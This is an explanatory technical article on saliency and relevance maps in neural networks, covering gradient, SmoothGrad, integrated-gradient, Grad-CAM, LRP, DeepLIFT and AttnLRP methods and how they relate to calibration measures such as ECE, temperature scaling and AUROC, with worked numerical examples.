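# Saliency and relevance maps in neural networks and their relation to calibrated confidence

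## What a saliency map shows and what calibrated confidence means

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values and returns a class and a probability. A saliency map, usually coloured like a heat map, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the answer. The network is calibrated if answers given with a probability of 90% are right nine times in ten, and the same holds at every other level. Saliency maps and calibration matter most where people act on the output. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes a workflow in medical imaging where images with low-confidence predictions go to a physician, which means that confident mistakes escape review. Whether a saliency map can help catch those mistakes depends on what the map and the probability each measure.

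### From pixels to a probability and a map

In his textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, Christoph Molnar runs a photograph of an octopus on the ocean floor through VGG-16, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The network assigns a probability of 70% to "eel".

Layers of arithmetic first reduce the pixel values to one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that every class gets a positive share and the shares add up to one:

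$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

A hypothetical network with three classes produces logits of 3.0 for eel, 2.0 for octopus and 0.2 for stingray. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, and the largest is the network's confidence in its answer. Some systems use "confidence" for a different number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) lists three formulas in current use, including one based on how widely the probability spreads over all the classes. The paper shows that, with three or more classes, this formula can rank two answers in the opposite order from the largest probability.

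Unlike classification, a saliency map requires choosing which output to explain. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribution map as the result of a function that takes a network, an input and a class, and gives every location a signed score for how much it adds to or takes from the evidence for that class. For an input with *p* parts, such as image locations, words in a sentence or columns in a table, the map is a vector of *p* numbers. For an image, software overlays these numbers as colours. With VGG-16, the octopus photograph has 1,000 maps, one for each class, including eel and stingray. Researchers normally show the map for the class that the network predicted.

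They also have to decide whether to explain the logit of that class or its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which presented class saliency maps that were among the first of their kind, used the logit. The paper gives a reason for this choice when it describes a related technique, which generates a typical image of a class. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. In the three-class example, lowering the octopus logit from 2.0 to 1.0 raises the eel probability from 0.70 to 0.84, even though the eel logit stays the same. A map of the eel probability would therefore highlight pixels that only lower the octopus logit. Calibration concerns only the probability, so researchers studying maps and researchers studying calibration often use different numbers from the same network.

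Attribution methods, which produce the maps, mostly either pass a signal back from the output through the layers or remove parts of the input and record what changes. Relevance maps come from the backward kind, using a fixed rule to distribute the output score layer by layer until it reaches the input. When a method removes part of an image, it has to fill the gap with a baseline, because an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. The baseline may be a black or grey patch or a blurred copy of the same region. Some backward methods also measure from a baseline. Suppose the eel logit falls from 3.0 to 1.8 when grey covers the octopus's arms, but only to 2.6 when a blur covers them. The arms then score 1.2 against the grey baseline and 0.4 against the blurred one, and both scores are correct because they measure slightly different changes to the image.

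Molnar's own maps show how hard the results can be to interpret. The network misclassified the octopus, yet SmoothGrad, a method that averages maps over noisy copies of the image, mostly marked the animal. The network classified a photograph of a dog with a book as "greyhound" at 35%. SmoothGrad marked the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM, another common method, marked only the area of the book. Molnar points out that there is no ground truth to settle such a disagreement.

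### Maps of where people look

Vision researchers also use the term "saliency map" for a prediction of where people will look. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) uses it this way, with a value for each location that ranks how likely viewers are to fixate it (rest their eyes there). Such a map involves no chosen class, and a researcher can score it against eye-tracker recordings by counting how often it ranks a place where someone looked above a comparison place.

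Stefani and colleagues train classifiers on image labels alone, compute each network's saliency map for its predicted class, and measure how closely that map agrees with a heat map of human gaze on the same picture. They call this agreement the map's fidelity to gaze. The measure is legitimate, but it doesn't show whether the map accurately reflects how the network classifies images. The network may well rely on cues that no person looks at to classify birds or X-rays.

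### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work on neural networks follows. A network is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability *p*, a share *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* is right:

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

If a network's confidence is calibrated, 80 out of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be right. This definition covers only the class that the network picks. A stricter one also requires the probabilities for all the other classes to be calibrated.

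Nobody can check the definition directly, since two answers seldom share exactly the same confidence. The usual remedy is to sort answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

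Here *n* is the number of answers and |B_m| is the number in bin *m*. For example, a network might give 100 answers, 50 with a confidence of 0.95 and 50 with a confidence of 0.65. If 80% of the first group are right, the gap is 0.15, and if 60% of the second group are right, the gap is 0.05. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. This network is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in both bins. It would be underconfident if its accuracy exceeded its confidence in both.

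The ECE changes with the choice of bins, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. If 80% of the answers in each group of the example were right, using two bins would give a gap of 0.15 in each and an ECE of 0.15. Putting all 100 answers into a single bin would give an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.80, so the ECE would drop to zero, because overconfidence in one half would cancel underconfidence in the other. Brom and Weigang warn that when each bin holds few answers, chance alone pushes the ECE up.

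### Temperature scaling

The standard correction is to divide all logits by one positive number *T*, the temperature, before softmax. With *T* = 2, the logits 3.0, 2.0 and 0.2 become 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1, and the probabilities change from 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04 to 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Engineers choose the *T* that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall (formally, the lowest cross-entropy) on labelled examples that the network did not see in training. The order of the classes does not change, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that always leaves the answers unchanged.

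Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, reduced it to 1.26%. They reported that networks of that period were typically overconfident, and suggested that this was because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by raising the probabilities it gives its predictions.

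That picture has since changed twice. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers were then among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested a later generation on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and found it underconfident. One such network, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. On out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the training data, scaling could make calibration worse. For EVA, another of these networks, it raised the ECE by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted images. A temperature fitted on clean photographs is unreliable for damaged ones, including images partly covered with grey, as in some attribution methods.

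### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A calibrated network can still be useless for finding mistakes. Mucsányi and colleagues give the extreme case of a network that is right 70% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.70 to every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets you would win. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

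Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.99 to every right answer and 0.90 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1 because every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one, and a user who knew to set a threshold of 0.95 would catch every mistake. But the network is very poorly calibrated, since none of the answers it gives 0.90 confidence are right. If half of all answers are wrong, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.90, or about 0.46.

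Real systems lie between these extremes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published results for language models on factual questions and finds most AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71 and well-calibrated confidence, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withholds 52% of the correct ones.

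Temperature scaling does little to improve discrimination. With two classes, it cannot change how answers rank by confidence. With three or more, it sometimes can, because its effect on an answer's confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. At *T* = 0.5, an answer at 0.49 with one rival also at 0.49 rises only to 0.50, while an answer at 0.48 with two rivals at 0.26 each rises to 0.63 and overtakes it. Such reordering is a side effect of fitting *T*.

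### Why a single map cannot be calibrated

Calibration can be judged only over a collection of answers given at similar confidence. As Brom and Weigang put it, calibration "says nothing about any single answer". The eel prediction at 70% was wrong, but that does not make the network miscalibrated, since a calibrated network should get three in ten such answers wrong. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) likewise treats calibration as a property of the network over a whole distribution of data, which cannot be evaluated on an individual sample.

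A saliency map, by contrast, describes one input and one chosen output, and its entries are not probabilities. A score of 1.2 for the octopus's arms means that the eel logit drops by 1.2 without them. The score doesn't forecast an event, such as an answer being correct, so a map can't be "calibrated" in the ordinary sense. Researchers can, however, reduce each map to one number, such as how tightly its scores cluster, and compare that number with correctness over thousands of inputs. The number may be calibrated, or discriminate well, or do neither.

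### Faithfulness and plausibility

A single map can be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. SmoothGrad's map of the octopus is plausible because it marks the animal, but we can't tell whether it is faithful by looking at it, since the network may have used the texture of the sea floor beside the animal rather than the animal's outline. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two properties. In their example, a judge reads an explanation of a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any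 explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and some input will always reveal where the two differ.

In one of their thought experiments, a system marks random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with marked punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the maps would not reflect how the model reached its answers. A map can therefore help people spot errors without being faithful. A faithful map may also fail to help them, because the map of a wrong answer may look just like the map of a right one.

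### Three questions about maps and confidence

Miscalibration may distort saliency maps made by removing parts of the input. These methods grey out or blur patches of an image and build the map from differences between the network's output probabilities for the altered images. If those probabilities are badly off, the differences may be too. Decker and colleagues argue that good calibration on intact images is not enough to prevent this.

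Whether saliency maps reveal errors is first a question of discrimination. The test is whether some number computed from a map ranks right answers above wrong ones, and whether it adds information beyond the confidence the network already provides. Calibration matters only if someone wants to read the number as a probability.

A saliency map can be computed for a measure of uncertainty, such as entropy, instead of for a class. Entropy is low when one class holds nearly all the probability and high when many classes share it. For the invented three-class network, a map of the entropy would mark the parts of the image that leave the probability split between eel and octopus, perhaps a murky patch where the arms should be. The map could faithfully show which parts of the image produced the entropy value even if the network were badly calibrated and that value were misleading.

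## Maps computed by passing back through the network

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, starts from the training loss and works from the last layer to the first to find how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Researchers get a saliency map by running the same procedure from the logit of one class back to the pixels. This takes about one extra pass through the network, however many pixels the image has.

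### The gradient map

The simplest method sends back the plain derivative. If *S<sub>c</sub>(x)* is the logit of class *c* for the image *x*, the map is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

The software runs the image forward through the network, sets the signal to 1 at the chosen logit and 0 at all others, and multiplies it by the derivatives of each layer on the way back. The result for each pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel changes. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of this rate, so a high score in their maps means that a small change in the pixel has a large effect on the logit, in either direction. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs. A possible reason is that a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite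 sign, although both are evidence for "ball".

How strongly the output reacts to a change in an input is different from how much that input contributed to the output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that produce a final capital of *C* = 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if an investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. A gradient map of a photograph likewise ranks pixels by how strongly the output would react to a small change in each one, not by how much each contributed.

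Gradient maps of photographs also look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues added noise to one photograph in tiny steps, keeping it too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. The likely cause, they conjecture, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, *z*) for an input *z*. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 when *z* crosses zero, and a deep network contains many of these jumps. They allow that the speckles could be faithful, since the network might depend on pixels scattered over the image.

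Temperature scaling does not change the pattern of a logit's gradient map, because dividing the logits by *T* divides every score in the map by *T*.

### Gradient times input

To get from sensitivity to contribution, the obvious step is the one the investor took, which is to multiply each gradient by the amount actually present:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model without a constant term, these scores add up to the output. A deep network is not linear, so the scores describe a linear approximation to it at this one image.

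Most software encodes black as 0, so multiplying the gradient by the input always gives a black pixel a score of 0. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the map of a correctly classified black ball on a white background would never highlight the ball. These maps look crisper than plain gradient maps, but some of the crispness comes from the image itself. An edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the map even if the gradients have none there.

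### SmoothGrad

If the speckles come from slopes that fluctuate over tiny distances, averaging the slopes over a small neighbourhood should remove them. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map for the noisy copy, repeats this *n* times and takes the average:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than plain gradient maps. This is evidence of plausibility, since they tested whether the highlights fell on the object. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth to test anything stronger.

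The noise can also push pixels outside the range of real images. If a pixel has a brightness of 250 on a scale that ends at 255, noise at 15% of the range pushes it past 255 in about 45% of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle to such samples and puts the share of this added noise at up to 12.62%.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient describes the network only near the image, and there the logit may have stopped responding. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input and a single ReLU:

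$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The output is 0 at *x* = 0, rises in step with *x* until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient and the gradient times the input are both 0, even though only the input can have moved the output from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad does not help here, because with noise of standard deviation 0.3, fewer than one noisy copy of the input in a thousand falls below 1, where the slope is not zero. An image classifier can saturate in the same way once it has ample evidence for a class, and the gradient map then gives low scores to the features that produced the answer.

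Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, follows the output all the way from a baseline *x′* to the input. It takes the gradient at every point on the straight line between them, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

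In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in output.

This agreement holds for any number of inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues use the name completeness for the property that the scores sum to the change in output between baseline and input:

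$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness also helps check the arithmetic. Software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With five steps, the example has gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 and a score of 0.8, which is 0.2 too low, so five steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The method therefore needs tens or hundreds of backward passes, compared with one for the gradient map.

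Sundararajan and colleagues apply the method to the probability of a class, so their maps divide the network's confidence among the pixels. If the network assigns the octopus photograph a 0.70 probability of being an eel and assigns a black image a probability near zero, the pixel scores add up to about 0.70. This holds whether or not the network is calibrated, because completeness concerns only the network's output.

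Completeness also does not determine how credit is divided among the inputs. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients credits *x*₁ with the entire output of 1, because *x*₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, switches the inputs on one at a time and averages their effects over the possible orders, which gives each input 0.5. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them is "somewhat subjective".

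The baseline is the usual weak point. A pixel that has the same value in the baseline as in the image scores 0, so with a black baseline the black ball vanishes again. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that gets a score near zero and also carries no signal. The second condition is needed because someone could doctor a photograph of a microscope until the network gives "elephant" a score of zero, and a map measured from that photograph would contain traces of the doctoring.

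Within these limits, researchers have used the method to find faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they require, and found that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, scan the image for learned patterns. For each pattern, a layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the pattern appears at each place. Late layers respond to large structures, such as parts of objects, and their feature maps still record where these are.

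Class activation mapping (CAM) works on networks that average each of the last feature maps into one number and compute every logit as a weighted sum of these numbers. A feature map's weight for "eel" is how much its pattern counts towards the "eel" logit. CAM takes the same weighted sum of the maps before they are averaged, which gives a score for each location. Networks without this design need new final layers and retraining.

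Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by replacing the learned weight with an average gradient. For each feature map *A<sup>k</sup>*, the method computes the derivative of the class's logit at all *Z* places in the grid and averages them. It then adds up the feature maps with these averages as weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

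Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A location where their values are 4 and 1 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A location where their values are 1 and 6 scores −0.7, which the saliency map shows as 0.

Grad-CAM and CAM produce the same map on networks with the CAM design. Selvaraju and colleagues compared both methods with gradient maps by drawing a box around the brightest region of each map and checking it against boxes that people had drawn around the object. The boxes from Grad-CAM were wrong for 56.5% of ImageNet photographs, against 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for gradient maps. CAM also required a modified network that made about three percentage points more classification errors. These results show that Grad-CAM locates objects better than gradient maps do, but not that it is more faithful.

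Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. For VGG-16, the grid is 14 by 14, so each score covers a 16-by-16-pixel square of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. Grad-CAM also sets negative totals to zero, which removes evidence against the class. A pattern that raises the logit on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right is missing from the map too, because averaging gives it a weight of zero. In Molnar's "greyhound" photograph, SmoothGrad marked the dog and Grad-CAM marked the book. The two maps may both have been computed correctly, since the methods measure different quantities at different layers.

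To add finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the stretched Grad-CAM map by a map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals at every ReLU. Guided backpropagation draws sharp outlines, but its maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph are nearly identical. Like some other backward methods, it also fails tests in which researchers randomise a network's weights and check whether the map changes.

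### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, gave up derivatives altogether. Their method, LRP for short, produces a relevance map by treating the output score as a fixed quantity and sharing it out backward, one layer at a time. Its central requirement is conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer has the same total:

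$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

The basic rule gives each input of a neuron a share in proportion to what it fed in. If input *x<sub>i</sub>* reaches neuron *j* through the weight *w<sub>ij</sub>*, and the neuron also adds a constant *b<sub>j</sub>*, its bias, then

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j} + b_j$$

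Suppose a neuron without a bias has inputs 2 and 1, weights 1.5 and −1, and a relevance of 2 to pass back. The inputs contribute 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 1 × (−1) = −1, which sum to 2. The first input therefore receives 3/2 × 2 = 3 and the second receives −1/2 × 2 = −1. These shares add up to the relevance of 2, and the negative share shows that the second input reduced the neuron's sum. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them.

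The shares become very large when the contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight were −2.9, the contributions would be 3 and −2.9, which sum to only 0.1, and the rule would split a relevance of 2 into shares of 60 and −58. The epsilon rule limits this by adding a small number ε, with the same sign as *z<sub>j</sub>*, to the denominator. With ε = 0.5, the shares shrink to about 10 and −9.7, but about 1.7 of the relevance of 2 is lost. Biases also absorb relevance, so in practice the pixel scores rarely add up exactly to the logit.

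Bach and colleagues also offer the αβ rule, which divides the positive and the negative contributions separately and scales them by α and β, two numbers that add up to one. A later variant, the γ rule, enlarges the positive weights before sharing out, which reduces noise. Applied to the neuron with weights 1.5 and −1, the rules give these shares:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
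| Basic | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| αβ, α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| By absolute size | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Bach and colleagues use a rule like the last one as a warning. It conserves relevance but marks the second input as supporting a neuron that the input inhibited. Conservation therefore constrains the rule but cannot by itself show that a relevance map is faithful.

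Negative shares show which parts of an input count against a class. Bach and colleagues computed the relevance map of a handwritten 2 for the class "6". The lower part of the digit scored positive, because a 6 has ink there too, and the arc at the top scored strongly negative. In one set of experiments, they encoded white as −1 and black as 1, so that neither colour was zero and blank paper could count as evidence.

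### DeepLIFT and the return of the gradient

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which combines LRP's single backward pass with a baseline. DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a reference input, and records the difference in each neuron's output between the two runs. It then distributes these differences back through the network instead of the outputs themselves.

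In the saturation example, changing *x* from its reference value of 0 to 2 changes the hidden ReLU's output from 1 to 0 and the network's output from 0 to 1. The ReLU's change accounts for the whole change in the network's output, and the change in *x* accounts for the whole change in the ReLU, so DeepLIFT gives *x* a score of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues say that both LRP and DeepLIFT avoid the saturation problem, but LRP's epsilon rule fails on their own example. At *x* = 2 the ReLU outputs 0 and contributes nothing, so the bias of 1 in the final step receives all the relevance and *x* receives none.

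Ancona and colleagues explain why by proving that the epsilon rule, with ε small enough to ignore, is gradient times input with one change. Where backpropagation multiplies by the slope of a neuron's activation function *g*, LRP multiplies by the ratio of output to input, *g*(*z*)/*z*. DeepLIFT multiplies by the average slope between the reference and the actual value. For a ReLU, *g*(*z*)/*z* is 1 when *z* is positive and 0 when it is negative, just like the slope. In a network whose only non-linear parts are ReLUs, the epsilon rule therefore produces the gradient-times-input map and also fails to account for saturation. If such a network has no biases, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives the same map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state the LRP result for networks without biases, where the scores also add up to the logit.

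With other activation functions, the methods give different results. The hyperbolic tangent flattens out for large inputs. At *z* = 2 its slope is 0.07 but its ratio of output to input is 0.48, so LRP, which uses the ratio, passes back almost seven times as much as a method that uses the slope. The sigmoid outputs about 0.5 for inputs near zero, which makes the ratio very large. At *z* = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave meaningless maps for networks with sigmoids, with the relevance concentrated on a few features.

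DeepLIFT has a problem of its own, which is that its scores can depend on how the network carries out a calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input:

$$f = \max\bigl(0,\ \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\bigr)$$

$$g = \max\bigl(0,\ \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\bigr)$$

With *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, both networks output 1. From a zero baseline, DeepLIFT scores the two inputs at 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and at 2 and −1 in the second, while integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. DeepLIFT therefore lacks what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, and they hold that LRP lacks it too. Whether LRP does depends on how it treats biases. If it assigns the bias a share, as in the basic rule above, it gives 3 and −1 for both networks, but these scores sum to 2 when the output is 1.

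Ancona and colleagues also found that DeepLIFT's scores fail to add up to the change in output when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, as the gates in some text-processing networks do. The transformer, the design behind today's language models and many image classifiers, relies on this kind of multiplication.

### Why attention weights are not contributions

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. In an attention layer, every token gathers information from the others. The layer compares a query vector *Q* from one token with a key vector *K* from another, turns the results into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values *V*:

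$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key vector. The weights in *A* are positive and sum to one for each token, so they can look like a saliency map when coloured in.

A word can receive most of the attention and still contribute little to the result. Suppose a token attends to "the" with weight 0.9 and to "octopus" with weight 0.1. If the relevant entry in the value vector is 0.1 for "the" and 5 for "octopus", then "the" contributes 0.09 to the result and "octopus" contributes 0.5, which is more than five times as much from a ninth of the attention.

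Attention weights are also the same whichever class is being explained, and because they are never negative, they cannot show evidence against a class. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, add that much of a language model's factual knowledge sits in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which attention weights leave out. Attention rollout chains together the attention maps of all layers, but the result is still not specific to a class, and on images it has a checkerboard pattern.

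### Relevance rules for transformers

Gradient times input can be computed for transformers, but *XAI for Transformers* (2022) finds that it breaks conservation in the attention layers and LayerNorm. LayerNorm rescales each token's vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Doubling every number in the vector leaves the result unchanged, so a small change in the direction of the input has no effect, and the gradient-times-input scores across this step sum to zero however large the output is.

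*XAI for Transformers* solves this problem by treating the parts that cause it, the attention weights and the standard deviation, as constants after the forward pass. An attention layer then becomes an ordinary weighted sum, to which the basic LRP rule applies, and gradient times input on this modified network produces the map. The map leaves out how the attention weights were computed. If the word "where" in a question steers attention towards the name of a city, the city gets relevance, but "where" gets none for steering attention.

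Achtibat and colleagues wanted to include that influence. Their method, AttnLRP, also sends relevance through the softmax, using a straight-line approximation at the current input. For a softmax with inputs *x<sub>i</sub>* and outputs *s<sub>i</sub>*, the rule is

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Bigl(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Bigr)$$

With inputs of 2 and 1, the softmax outputs are 0.73 and 0.27. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first output and none at the second, the inputs receive 2 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.54 and 1 × (0 − 0.27) = −0.27. The total relevance therefore falls from 1 to 0.27. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that each output of a softmax over *N* inputs is 1/*N* even when all the inputs are zero, so part of the output belongs to a kind of hidden bias. Earlier rules that kept the total constant could become numerically unstable.

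When two quantities are multiplied, as *A* and *V* are, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. The method takes about as much computation as one backward pass. In tests on language models such as LLaMa 2 and on vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues report that its maps were more faithful than attention maps and the maps from gradient methods and earlier LRP variants. AttnLRP also scores neurons inside the network. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", the researchers used it to find a neuron that responds to text about cold and another that responds to text about dry climates. When they disabled the first and activated the second, the model's answer changed from "Arctic" to "Desert". This is stronger evidence than a convincing map because it tested whether the neurons affected the answer.

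Researchers still disagree about whether relevance should pass through the softmax. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares relevance scores with the effect of deleting one token at a time, and finds that they agree better when relevance bypasses the softmax and flows only through the values, as in the frozen network. The paper also shows that AttnLRP's rule for products, which splits relevance equally between two factors, violates implementation invariance. If a computer multiplies three numbers as (*ab*)*c*, *a* receives a quarter of the relevance, but if it multiplies them as *a*(*bc*), *a* receives half, even though the product is the same.

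*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) found that relevance was being lost at the input end of the network. Transformers need extra signals, called positional encodings, to tell the order of the tokens. Earlier relevance rules ignored these signals, which broke conservation and discarded any relevance that a token had because of its position. The paper adds rules that assign relevance to positions.

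### Backward rules since 2025

Every new architecture needs its own set of LRP rules, and a mistake is hard to spot in a heat map. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the main LRP rules for transformers, including AttnLRP's, can all be implemented as gradient times input with modified derivatives, much as Ancona and colleagues showed for older networks. It also notes that early transformer versions of LRP left out the feed-forward layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) removes the dependence on architecture by working on the graph of elementary operations that software already records to compute gradients. If an operation lacks a value needed to divide its relevance among its inputs, the algorithm creates a placeholder, called a "promise", and fills it in further along the graph.

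*HiLRP* (2026), a method for vision transformers, returns to freezing the attention weights. It assigns one rule to each type of building block, stops with an error if a normalisation step has not been given its rule, and records the total relevance at each stage to show where any is lost. It can start from any differentiable number instead of a logit, so it could be used to map uncertainty. Relevance scores are now also used to steer models, as well as to inspect them. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes AttnLRP scores for tokens while a model is generating text about an image, and uses them to reduce invented content.

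*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives new rules by treating the backward pass as a two-player game. Play starts at the output, and at each neuron the player whose turn it is either stops or moves to one of the neuron's inputs. The turn passes to the opponent when a move follows a negative weight. A pixel's score is the weight of the routes that reach it on one player's turn minus the weight of those that reach it on the other's. Different versions of the game reproduce the gradient and the αβ rule, and changing how the players choose their routes produces maps that no earlier rule gives.

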